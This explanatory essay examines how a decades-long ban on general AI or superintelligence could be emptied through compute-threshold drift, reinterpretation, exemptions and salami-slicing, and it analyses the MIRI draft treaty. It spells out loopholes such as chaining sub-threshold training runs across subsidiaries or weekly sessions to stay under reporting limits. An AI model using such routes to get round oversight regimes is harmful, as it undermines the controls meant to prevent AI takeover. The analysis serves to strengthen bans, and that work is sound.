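# How a Long-Lived Ban on General AI Could Be Hollowed Out by Redefinitions and Exemptions

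## What a ban on general AI would forbid, and how it could be emptied without being broken

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive tasks at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human level. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted laws and treaties that would forbid one or the other for decades, or permanently, while letting people use narrower systems. A permitted tool is any AI system, such as a translation model or a program that reads X-rays, that a ban of this kind allows because it is narrow, small, supervised or licensed.

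A ban on general AI could be broken, but it could also be hollowed out. A hollowed-out ban stays in force, with its text intact and nobody violating it, but it gradually stops preventing what its drafters feared.

Nearly all the proposals use the word "superintelligence", though some also cover less capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill in the US Congress, applies the word to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the definitions above, the bill would ban general AI.

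### The 2025 statement and the argument over it

The best-known call for a ban dates from 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that a group of scientists and public figures had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they signed, calls for the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. In a US poll it released with the statement, 64% of respondents agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that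 it is safe and controllable.

Even here the definition varies. The paragraph above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, uses "most" instead. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute it could determine whether a particular system is legal.

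The statement has no end date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the halt they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to last "potentially decades". The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty with no time limit, although Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

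The case for so long a halt starts from how developers make these systems. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets a modern AI's billions or trillions of numerical weights, and no one can reliably tell from the weights what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, before they build something able to disempower humanity for good. Society usually regulates a technology after the first accidents, but an accident of this kind might leave nobody able to regulate. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider that far above what any other industry would be allowed. Because nobody knows when alignment will be solved, the ban can't be given an end date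 in advance. It also has to be global, because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Opponents reply that people will also die during the wait. Bostrom points out that some 170,000 people die every day, many from causes that superintelligent medicine might remove. In the simplest version of his model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so an immediate launch with probability x of killing everyone still lengthens expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If safety improves over time, some delay is worthwhile, but typically only a single-digit number of years, far short of decades, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. However, the calculation counts only people now alive and depends heavily on the assumption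 that success would nearly abolish ageing. Daniel Castro, president of a Washington technology think tank, raised another objection in a statement for ITIF (2026), arguing that China would carry on regardless and an American ban would give it the lead. That argument is contested. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, finds conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

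### Why a ban needs something to measure

On the day OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A law that banned "general AI" without defining it would have left courts to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal. They would have had to settle which tasks count as cognitive, how many make "most", whether human level means the level of an average adult or of a specialist, and how many silly mistakes the system may make. Inspectors can't measure any of this directly, so people who draft bans look for something they can count that rises roughly as the danger does.

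The favourite measure is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to adjust a model's weights until its outputs fit the data. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 20 billion weights that trains on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. They put DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about four times that threshold. Training compute is attractive to an enforcer because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find.

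A computation threshold on the main training run does not cover two later stages. The first is post-training, which consists of further, usually smaller rounds of training that teach a model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps or use software. The second is inference, the running of the finished model. A model that uses more computation on a question at inference can often answer it better, with no change in its weights.

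Nor does it catch better methods. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less arithmetic, and effective compute is the usual way to express this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If methods become ten times more efficient, a run at a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP yields roughly what a run of 10^25 FLOP would have yielded in the base year. Every developer can then obey the unchanged limit and still build systems of a class it once excluded. Political scientists call it "drift" when a rule's effect shifts because the world changed and the rule did not.

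A stand-in can also cover too much. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that existing models already have such traits, and cited the sponsors' own press release, in which they say that today's models can automate research. An overbroad ban may well be more fragile than a narrower one, because outlawing things people use every day leads many people with legitimate uses to seek exceptions.

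In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the two opponents debate whether a law needs to define superintelligence. Ball, a former White House adviser, thought almost any statutory definition would forbid an AI that has largely solved mathematics, outdoes any lawyer or programmer and speeds up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030, without the catastrophic risks. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Drug regulators, he argued, make manufacturers measure side effects and persuade independent experts, and never wrote a special rule against medicines that cause missing limbs. An AI developer could likewise have to show that a system will stay under control.

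That avoids the word "general", but the measurement problem seems to return, since somebody must decide how much evidence of control is enough. Tegmark's own example of a nuclear reactor depends on a figure, a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and a later regulator could weaken whatever standard an earlier one picked.

### A test for hollowing out

A ban can lose force in three ways, which call for different remedies. An open breach is conduct that the ban plainly forbids, or a formal withdrawal from it. A company that trains a model at a hundred times the limit is in breach even if it does so secretly. Planned relaxation means loosening a ban because a condition set in advance has been met. The 2025 statement sets two such conditions, and part of the US bill works the same way. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial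 superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), the bill pairs a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI that ends when federal safety rules exist. If the pause ends for that reason, the law has worked as written.

For hollowing out, a usable test is this: the ban is formally intact, but activity its authors meant to stop is now allowed.

A ban is hollowed out when it stops serving its purpose without being openly repealed. A regulator who exempts spam filters from a clumsily worded ban narrows it but doesn't hollow it out, because nobody meant to stop spam filters. If a parliament repeals the ban after a public fight, that does defeat its purpose, but voters can see it happen.

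It can be hard to establish what a ban was meant to prevent. Purpose clauses help. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rules out superintelligence "by any means", and a draft British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, gives its purpose as "effective prevention". A reader in 2040 could compare the practice of the day with either phrase. But the members of a coalition rarely share one purpose. Among the signatories that Hardin quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the 2025 statement as a demand for adequate safety measures and hardly a ban, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If scientists one day agreed that they could build such a machine safely, that would satisfy Russell's purpose but not Moore's, and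 each could accuse the other of misreading the text they both signed.

Conditions for planned relaxation can be hollowed out in the same way. "Broad scientific consensus" is a clear enough condition, but it won't constrain a government that wants the ban gone if that government appoints the panel that declares the consensus.

### Four routes

Permitted tools can get stronger. A ban might allow software for designing drugs, as long as each model stays under a compute limit. After six years of better methods, that software could do the work of a very good chemist. If a customer then connected it to a coding tool, a planning tool and a web browser, all of them permitted, the combined system could run a small research company. Each component would have a valid licence, but no official would be responsible for licensing the combined system.

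Officials can also change what the words cover. They can do this by redefinition, which means formally amending a defined term or number, such as raising a limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. They can also do it by reinterpretation, which means reading the same words differently and tends to attract less attention. For example, a ban might cover systems that act "without human supervision". In the ban's second year, an agency might take supervision to mean that a person approves each action. By the seventh year, new officials might accept that a person who could look at the logs is supervising.

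Exemptions explicitly permit what the ban otherwise forbids, and the exemption for safety research is the hardest to refuse. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball argued that nobody can establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone. Somebody has to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting, he said, so a ban ends up giving a specially sanctioned group a monopoly on the forbidden work. In a hypothetical case, a national laboratory gets permission to train one oversized model to study shutdown controls, and the model turns out to be useful for breaking codes. The security services ask for access and then for a successor, although the laboratory's permission is still written for safety research.

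The last route is salami-slicing, which means reaching a forbidden result by steps too small to provoke a response. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system work for one hour before a person must check on it. The industry asks for an hour and a half, with good safety data, and gets it. Each later request also raises the limit by half. After twelve approvals, the system may run unchecked for 1.5^12 hours, or about 130, which is more than five days. The regulator would probably have rejected a single request to go from one hour to five days. Any of the other changes can also be made this way, since exemptions and the interpretation of a word can both be widened a little at a time.

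### An imaginary ban over ten years

The routes reinforce one another, as an invented case illustrates. Suppose forty countries sign a treaty whose stated purpose is to prevent AI "able to do most cognitive tasks at or above human level". Under its working rules, no training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, every permitted tool needs a licence for one named field, and a person must approve any action with legal or financial effect. One guarded institute may exceed the training limit to study how to control AI. For simplicity, suppose also that training methods double in efficiency every year.

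For three years the treaty looks like a success. Efficiency has risen eightfold, so the licensed AI tax adviser is better than most human tax advisers. People are pleased, because the treaty was also meant to give them good tools.

In year four, a hospital asks whether it may tune a licensed model on its own records without counting the original developer's computation against the limit. The treaty's secretariat rules that each run counts separately, which is sensible in the hospital's case. A large developer then uses the ruling to train a model with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and have four subsidiaries continue the training in turn, each with the same amount. The final model has been trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but no single run has exceeded the limit.

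Meanwhile, users complain about clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day, so regulators loosen the approval rule. They let users approve actions in batches of ten, then as a daily plan, then as a monthly budget. After a serious cyberattack in year six, the members add a two-year defence exemption, which they renew in year eight with little debate. Contractors who learn better training methods on the exempt systems use them in their civilian products, so the efficiency figure keeps rising. The understaffed licensing office merges tax, accounting and contract law into "professional services", and later merges that with many other fields.

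By year ten, efficiency has grown by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A civilian model that has been through five chained runs has the effective compute of a 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP run in year zero, about 4,600 times what the limit represented when the forty countries signed. A company sells it under one broad licence, with a monthly budget in place of supervision, and it does most office work better than most people do. The treaty is now hollow by the test above, even though nobody has withdrawn or paid a fine and the text still contains the purpose clause and the 10^24 limit.

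Drift in methods did most of the damage to the ban's limit on compute. Without the year-four ruling, the factor would still be 1,024, whereas the ruling alone, with methods frozen, would give 4.5. The drafters also relied on the approval rule, which required a person's approval before a capable system could act in the world. That safeguard was lost because people chose to give it up, not because of drift.

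The members could have cancelled the assumed efficiency gains exactly by halving the limit every year, which would have brought it to about 10^21 FLOP in year ten. By then it would also have covered a great many small, harmless models, whose owners would all have wanted exemptions. Members who can lower the limit can usually raise it too. The example is not evidence that real bans decay. It assumes a convenient doubling rate and obliging officials, and the outcome would be different with a stubborn secretariat or slower efficiency gains.

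### What there is to go on

No ban on general AI has ever been in force, so there is no record of how one holds up over time. The 2025 statement is not binding. ABC News noted that the US bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to back a ban, but the government declined to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

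The evidence is therefore indirect, and some kinds are stronger than others. Theories of bargaining and institutions can explain why people let small steps pass, but not how often they do. The wording of the drafts shows where a future official would have discretion. Measurements of AI progress are the firmest numbers available and bear directly on drift, though a working ban would slow some of the research behind them. Older prohibitions, such as those on weapons and certain kinds of research, have existed for decades, but a ban on software might not age the way they did. Existing limits on AI, in law and in companies' own policies, are closest in subject, but they are only a few years old and none bans general AI.

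## Theories of why small steps go unopposed

A regulator who would never let an AI system run unchecked for five days might still approve twelve small extensions that add up to five days. Lawyers, strategists and political scientists have tried to explain why this happens. Most had gun control, Berlin or the welfare state in mind, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a ban on general AI.

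### Slippery slopes in law

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take decision B, which you oppose. A sensible line between A and B may well exist, but the outcome depends on whether the people who decide later will draw it there. Volokh describes several ways A can lead to B, four of which bear on an AI ban.

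In a cost-lowering slope, taking one step makes the next one cheaper. Suppose a town votes on street cameras. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon wipe, and 60% want face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of the people in each of the two pro-camera groups think that any system costs too much. If the town votes on the full system straight away, it gets 42% and fails. The modest system gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, the expense no longer deters anyone, and 60% vote to add face recognition. The people who wanted only the modest system have helped bring about the result they most disliked, even though no voter's view of surveillance has changed.

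Under an AI ban, a computing cluster could play the same role as the cameras. Suppose the members build one guarded facility, big enough to train forbidden systems, so that researchers can study how to control them. Nobody would have paid for such a facility just to design drugs or plan military logistics, but once the chips and guards are in place, adding another use costs little. Experience also makes further exemptions easier, as Volokh points out. Officials who have supervised one exempt project know how to supervise another, and voters who doubted their competence have less reason to.

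An attitude-altering slope changes people's minds, because those without the time to study a question often treat the law as evidence about it. Someone who knows nothing about peyote might think Congress gets such decisions right 70% of the time, and conclude that a drug it banned is probably dangerous. Volokh expects the effect to be stronger when the subject is complicated and people trust the body that decides, and weaker when they already have firm views. AI licensing seems to fit the first description. If an agency has let companies run AI agents unsupervised for a day, many people will assume that a day is safe when they consider whether to allow two.

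People can also learn the wrong lesson from an exemption. If a year passes without accidents, the exemption's supporters will credit the safeguards, although it may just have been luck. The agency that granted the exemption will often also judge how it went.

An enforcement-need slope normally makes a ban stricter. In Volokh's marijuana example, any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A harsh ban would get only 50% at first and fail, but a mild ban passes with 60%. People then break the mild ban openly. A fifth of the voters had wanted marijuana to stay legal but prefer a harsh law to one that everybody ignores. They now side with the ban's strongest supporters, and harsh enforcement passes with 60%. Similarly, if a few companies flouted a lightly policed compute limit, voters who had doubted the ban might demand inspections and prison terms.

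But that outcome depends on the sizes of the groups. Voters who can't stand an unenforced law would also put up with having no law. With the numbers in the marijuana example, 40% would vote to repeal the mild ban. If more of the public had been lukewarm from the start, the same embarrassment could have led to an amnesty and a higher limit.

Small-change tolerance is closest to what most people mean by a slippery slope. Voters and legislators spend their limited time on big changes and defer to officials on small ones. Journalists rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a series. Anyone who fights over a minor amendment also risks looking like a crank, and that risk deters moderate opponents more than people who badly want the change. The AI equivalent might be a technical notice on how developers should count FLOP when they reuse part of an old model. Perhaps a few hundred people would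 read it, and many of them would work for developers.

### Vague words

Some slippery slopes start from the wording of a rule. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step a million times seems to prove that a million grains aren't a heap either. This is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap, and it arises with any word that has no sharp boundary, such as "narrow", "general" or "supervised".

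An official faced with the paradox can stop at an arbitrary point, but Rizzo and Whitman explain in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* why that is harder when every decision needs a justification. They treat slippery slopes in law and policy as slopes of arguments. Once an official accepts an argument for one case, the next applicant can reuse it, and the official has to explain why a slightly different case deserves a different answer. They call one version of this process "sorites with precedent".

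Suppose a ban permits "narrow" medical AI, and a licensing officer approves a program that reads chest X-rays. A program that reads every kind of scan is hardly different. Letting it write up its findings is another small step, and so is letting it suggest a treatment. A law firm then applies for the same kind of program the hospital has, one that reads files, writes up findings and suggests what to do.

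Each comparison is reasonable, but the basis for comparison has shifted from the subject (medicine) to the type of task (reading and advising). In Rizzo and Whitman's example, an orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because of its shape, but it doesn't follow that an orange resembles a cigar. Similarity depends on a theory of what matters. An official who has written down what "narrow" is meant to achieve, such as ensuring that no single system can replace a whole research team, can say which resemblances count. An official with only the word "narrow" and a file of past approvals will struggle to refuse the law firm.

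A numerical limit such as 10^24 FLOP ends disputes over wording. Rizzo and Whitman include an arbitrary stopping rule among their ways of coping with slippery slopes. But the next applicant can ask why the limit is 10^24 rather than slightly higher, and there is little reason for that exact number.

### Salami tactics and the cost of objecting

Most people on these slopes mean well, but strategists have also studied people who take small steps on purpose. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling supposes that a child must have invented salami tactics. Told to stay out of the water, the child sits on the bank with bare feet in it. The child then stands up, which puts no more of the child under water, and starts walking about at the same depth. Before long the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

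In Thomas Schelling's example, a child who is told not to go in the water can dip his feet in without clearly disobeying, because his parents never defined "in the water". Schelling thought that most commitments are unclear at the margins, because nobody can write down every detail and enforcing every detail isn't worthwhile. An opponent can test the limit with a small violation, call it an accident if anyone objects, and continue if nobody does. A developer whose training run ends 2% over the compute limit could blame a counting error. If the inspectors don't object, 2% over becomes the limit in practice.

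The political scientist Richard Maass put the idea into a formal model in *Salami Tactics* (2021). One state changes the situation without asking, and its rival then either accepts the change or retaliates. The rival accepts if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. So the tactic suits a state that can make a hard-to-reverse change at little loss to itself, against a rival that would lose a lot by retaliating. It also works better when the state can make further gains that its rival doesn't foresee. Releasing an AI model can be hard to reverse, since no inspector can recall it once its developer has published the weights. Anyone who asks for an exemption also has a reason to present it as the last one they'll need, so that opponents don't expect further requests.

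A sensible defender can lose a lot this way. Suppose a ban faces 20 steps. The defender loses 3 units of whatever they care about with each unopposed step, but would lose 10 by contesting it. Letting the step pass is the better choice each time, yet after all 20 the defender has lost 60.

A defender who looks ahead would consider how likely one fight is to end the whole series. If that chance is p, contesting the first step saves 60p on average, so it is worth doing when 60p > 10, or when p is above one in six. Winning only a single step isn't enough, because a defender who fought and won all 20 separately would spend 200 to save 60.

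Delay makes the odds worse, because there is less left to save:

| Step contested | Loss still to come | Chance of ending the series that makes a fight worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | above 17% |
| 6 | 45 | above 22% |
| 11 | 30 | above 33% |
| 16 | 15 | above 67% |
| 18 | 9 | none is high enough |

Real defenders are usually worse placed than this because they rarely know that 20 steps are coming. A defender who thinks 20 steps and a single step are equally likely expects a loss of (60 + 3) / 2, or 31.5, so p has to exceed 32%. An official who will leave office after four steps may count a loss of only 12, in which case p has to exceed 83%.

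A treaty adds another difficulty because the loss is divided among its members. If forty countries share the loss of 60 equally, each loses 1.5. A country that objects bears the full burden of 10 alone, so on these numbers no country would gain by objecting, even if it were certain to win. That suggests giving the job of objecting to a body that all the members fund.

### Red lines with gaps

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) asked which limits an opponent is most likely to exploit. A red line is a limit that a state threatens to defend. A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes without permission, hoping the other side will tolerate it. In Altman's theory, four weaknesses make a red line vulnerable: it can be arbitrary (nothing important changes at that exact point), imprecise (people disagree about where it lies), unverifiable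 (nobody can tell who has crossed it), or incomplete (the forbidden result can be reached without crossing it).

The terms of a ban on general AI could be arbitrary, incomplete, imprecise and hard to verify. A compute limit is precise but arbitrary, and it is also incomplete if it covers only the main training run. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is imprecise, and inspectors would have trouble verifying what a company's staff do when they "supervise" a system.

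Altman tested the theory on a set of territorial disputes and, using declassified documents, on two crises, the Berlin crisis of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without firing on anyone. The Western powers responded with an airlift, which Soviet forces could have stopped only by attacking aircraft. Altman argues that states in such crises look for ways to gain ground without being the first to shoot, and that the older literature on threats and resolve underestimated how much this matters.

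The territorial data cover seizures of small parts of another state's territory since 1918. Two-thirds targeted a grey area, such as an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an unclear border. Maass reports that Altman also found that states have won territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats since the First World War. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counts 36 seizures of islands in about a century, of which only the one in the Falklands provoked a war.

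There is good evidence that states can get away with one limited gain, but much less that they can get away with a long series of them, as salami tactics require. Most of the land grabs were one-offs. Only a few states since 1918 have taken territory from the same neighbour bit by bit in peacetime, and the best-known example is Germany in the 1930s. The two-thirds figure is also hard to interpret alone, because states may quarrel more over islands and unclear borders.

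The theory also assumes that nobody wants to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* offers a counterexample from Kargil in 1999, when Pakistani troops slipped across the line dividing Kashmir and occupied positions on the Indian side. India used force as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan ended up giving back what it had taken. By analogy, a regulator who can suspend a licence within a week is in a much stronger position against small trespasses than one whose only real penalty is to bomb a data centre.

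"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) is a scheme with heavy penalties, in which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's destabilising AI projects. One of its proponents, Dan Hendrycks, suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that such a line is open to salami-slicing. New models speed up AI researchers gradually, so a rival would struggle at any point to justify claiming that the other side had crossed it. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can more easily observe.

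### Iran's enrichment steps

A modern example is Iran's nuclear programme, which expanded in steps with clear dates. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, which is enough for power stations. Bombs normally need about 90%. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran raised enrichment to about 4.5% in July 2019, 20% in January 2021 and 60% in April 2021. In early 2023 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles at 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Iran kept 60% as its official level, and its stockpile of uranium enriched to that level passed 400 kilograms by June 2025.

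No government went to war over any one of those increases. American warnings were vague about how much would be too much. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller) quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office, and his envoy's warning against advances that came "too close for comfort". Neither gave a percentage. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) was still urging American policymakers to work out how to set a line and enforce it.

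The percentages were also a poor guide to how far Iran had come. Enriching uranium to 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so the later rise from 20% to 60% looks large but took comparatively little extra work. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, had already complained that governments preferred tangible indicators and gave too little attention to a country's goals. FLOP counts could mislead a regulator in the same way.

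Iran is an imperfect example of hollowing out, because its opponents saw each increase as an open breach. Iran replied that the text of the deal allowed it to stop complying after the United States withdrew. The steps were also eventually punished, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined in nine days later.

Schelling wrote that salami tactics don't always work, and thought that the Soviets had misjudged how much the Americans would tolerate in Cuba. He suggested that a defender who can't draw a precise line may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably. Courts would stop a licensing agency from punishing people at random, but the agency could pick a few small irregularities each year and investigate them far more thoroughly than they seem to deserve.

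### When nobody takes a step

Drift can weaken a policy without any steps at all, because circumstances change while the rules stay the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described this in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. Conservatives had mostly failed to abolish the big social programmes, but work and family life had become less secure, so the unchanged programmes covered a smaller share of the risks people faced.

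Hacker argues that drift can be deliberate. People who wanted less social protection didn't have to win a vote to cut it, because they could block attempts to update it. The US federal minimum wage is a simpler example. It reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and stayed there, and over the next 15 years inflation took away nearly a third of its value. Under an AI ban with a fixed compute limit, developers could oppose every proposal to lower the limit, which would sound much more moderate than campaigning to raise it.

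In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen list drift with other forms of gradual change, including layering and conversion. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones, as legislators do when they attach exemptions to a ban. Conversion means turning an existing rule to a different purpose, often by reinterpreting it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar change in vocabulary. It argues that people in AI safety have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "verification and validation", to support claims that nobody can verify. If a ban allowed only "validated" systems, a looser definition of that word would allow more systems.

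James Mahoney and Thelen went further in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) and tried to predict which kind of change a rule will undergo. They ask whether defenders of the rule can block amendments, and how much discretion officials have in applying it:

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block amendments** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders can't block amendments** | Displacement (new rules replace the old) | Conversion |

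Campaigners for an AI ban will usually want it to be hard to amend, which puts the ban in the top row. That protects the text from a hostile government but leaves the ban exposed to layering and drift. The scheme also needs adjusting for compute limits, since a fixed FLOP limit would be subject to drift even if officials had no discretion.

Treaties are especially likely to become outdated because amending one needs the consent of many governments. In *Jurisprudential Space Junk* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared treaties overtaken by technology to dead satellites, which stay in orbit after they have stopped being useful and can get in the way of newer ones. In 1907, a conference at The Hague prohibited dropping explosives from balloons and similar new craft until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The declaration is technically still in force for the few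 states that accepted it, even though aircraft dropped bombs in both world wars.

### Where the theories fall short

These theories don't show that small steps usually lead somewhere bad. Volokh, who takes slippery slopes seriously, notes that societies create police forces even though some have ended up serving police states. He also concedes that slippery slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time and always prefer the option nearest to their favourite. If such voters reject a further step today, they'll still reject it after the first step has been taken.

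A slippery-slope argument is a fallacy if it omits the mechanism. For example, "If we license an AI tutor, we'll end up with superintelligence" doesn't explain why the people who approved the tutor would approve the later steps. Rizzo and Whitman require three parts: an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. They also describe objections that even a complete argument must answer.

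One objection to slippery-slope arguments is that later officials can refuse the bad step when it comes. Volokh answers that different people, with different views, may be deciding by then. Another objection is that a foreseeable bad ending should already count against the first step. The defender who looks ahead in the 20-step example does count it, but only because that defender knows how many steps there will be.

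For a ban meant to last decades, the hardest objection to answer seems to be about whose judgment should prevail, since officials in 2045 will know things about controlling AI that nobody knows now. If they loosen the ban, it may be because the public has grown numb to the danger or because people have learned something. Volokh accepts that what one person calls desensitisation another calls learning, and no formula separates the two.

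It is also hard to count how often slippery slopes occur. Rizzo and Whitman observe that a warning may persuade people not to take the first step, in which case the slide doesn't happen and a historian would miss it. On the other hand, people tend to remember the first steps that led to disaster and forget the many that led nowhere.

Small steps can also make a law stricter, and people's dislike of seeing it flouted is only one reason. Volokh points out that gun registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia. He can't prove that registration helped to cause confiscation, but governments that know where the guns are can collect them more cheaply. Similarly, once inspectors had a registry of AI chips to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a limit of 10^23 would cost much less to enforce than if they had to start from scratch. The ban's existence might also persuade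 people who had never thought about general AI that it must be dangerous.

Refusing every change also has drawbacks. With the numbers above, a defender loses 10 by objecting to a request and 60 if a full series goes through. Even if every objection succeeded, objecting to every request would be worthwhile only if more than one request in six was the start of a series. If only one in ten is, a defender who fights ten requests loses 100 to prevent a loss of 60. Nine harmless applicants, perhaps including hospitals, also go without something useful.

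Volokh describes a related problem, the slippery slope inefficiency, in which people reject a good proposal because they fear what it might lead to. His remedy is a firm barrier against the later, unwanted steps. A constitutional right to own guns, for example, could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would no longer expect it to end in confiscation. The AI equivalent would be an upper limit that no agency could waive, with exceptions allowed below it. Because of drift, that limit would have to fall over time, so its drafters would need to make it easy to lower and very hard to raise.

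## Where the wording of drafted AI bans leaves room for change

MIRI has published two versions of a draft treaty against superintelligence, and neither makes the compute limit harder to raise than to lower. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is an appendix to Scher and colleagues' paper. They share most of their text but give different people the power to change it.

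### What the MIRI treaty forbids

Article II of the website version defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely. Read literally, the definition also excludes a system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't destroy humanity. So the drafters added a presumption that any developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, which means an inspector only has to count the operations used in training.

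Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means" and activities that "materially advance" towards it "as described in this Treaty". The last five words tie the broad prohibition to the specific limits in later articles. A developer who stays within every limit can argue that the treaty doesn't describe its work. If officials raise a limit, the prohibition in Article I arguably narrows too.

Article IV sets the limits:

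- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.
- Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting them.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval.

The drafters closed some loopholes. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a developer might claim that a low-precision operation should count as a fraction of a normal one. Under Article II, inspectors use whichever way of counting gives the higher total. The post-training limit would also have stopped the chain of subsidiaries in the imaginary treaty. Another purpose of the limit is to restrict changes to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of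 them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they might stop large modifications.

The drafters don't explain when two training runs count as one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, could do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week, and clusters of up to that size may stay outside monitored buildings. Suppose a company trains its model a little further every week on such a cluster, using just under 10^22 FLOP each time. After a year it has used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit, without reporting anything. Whether it has broken the treaty depends on what counts as one run. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, which could mean one week's session or the whole year's work. A strict agency would add the sessions up, but a lenient one could count them separately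 under the same wording.

The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that the limit of 16 chips is twice the one their book had earlier described as clearly safe, although they expect it to remain safe for some time.

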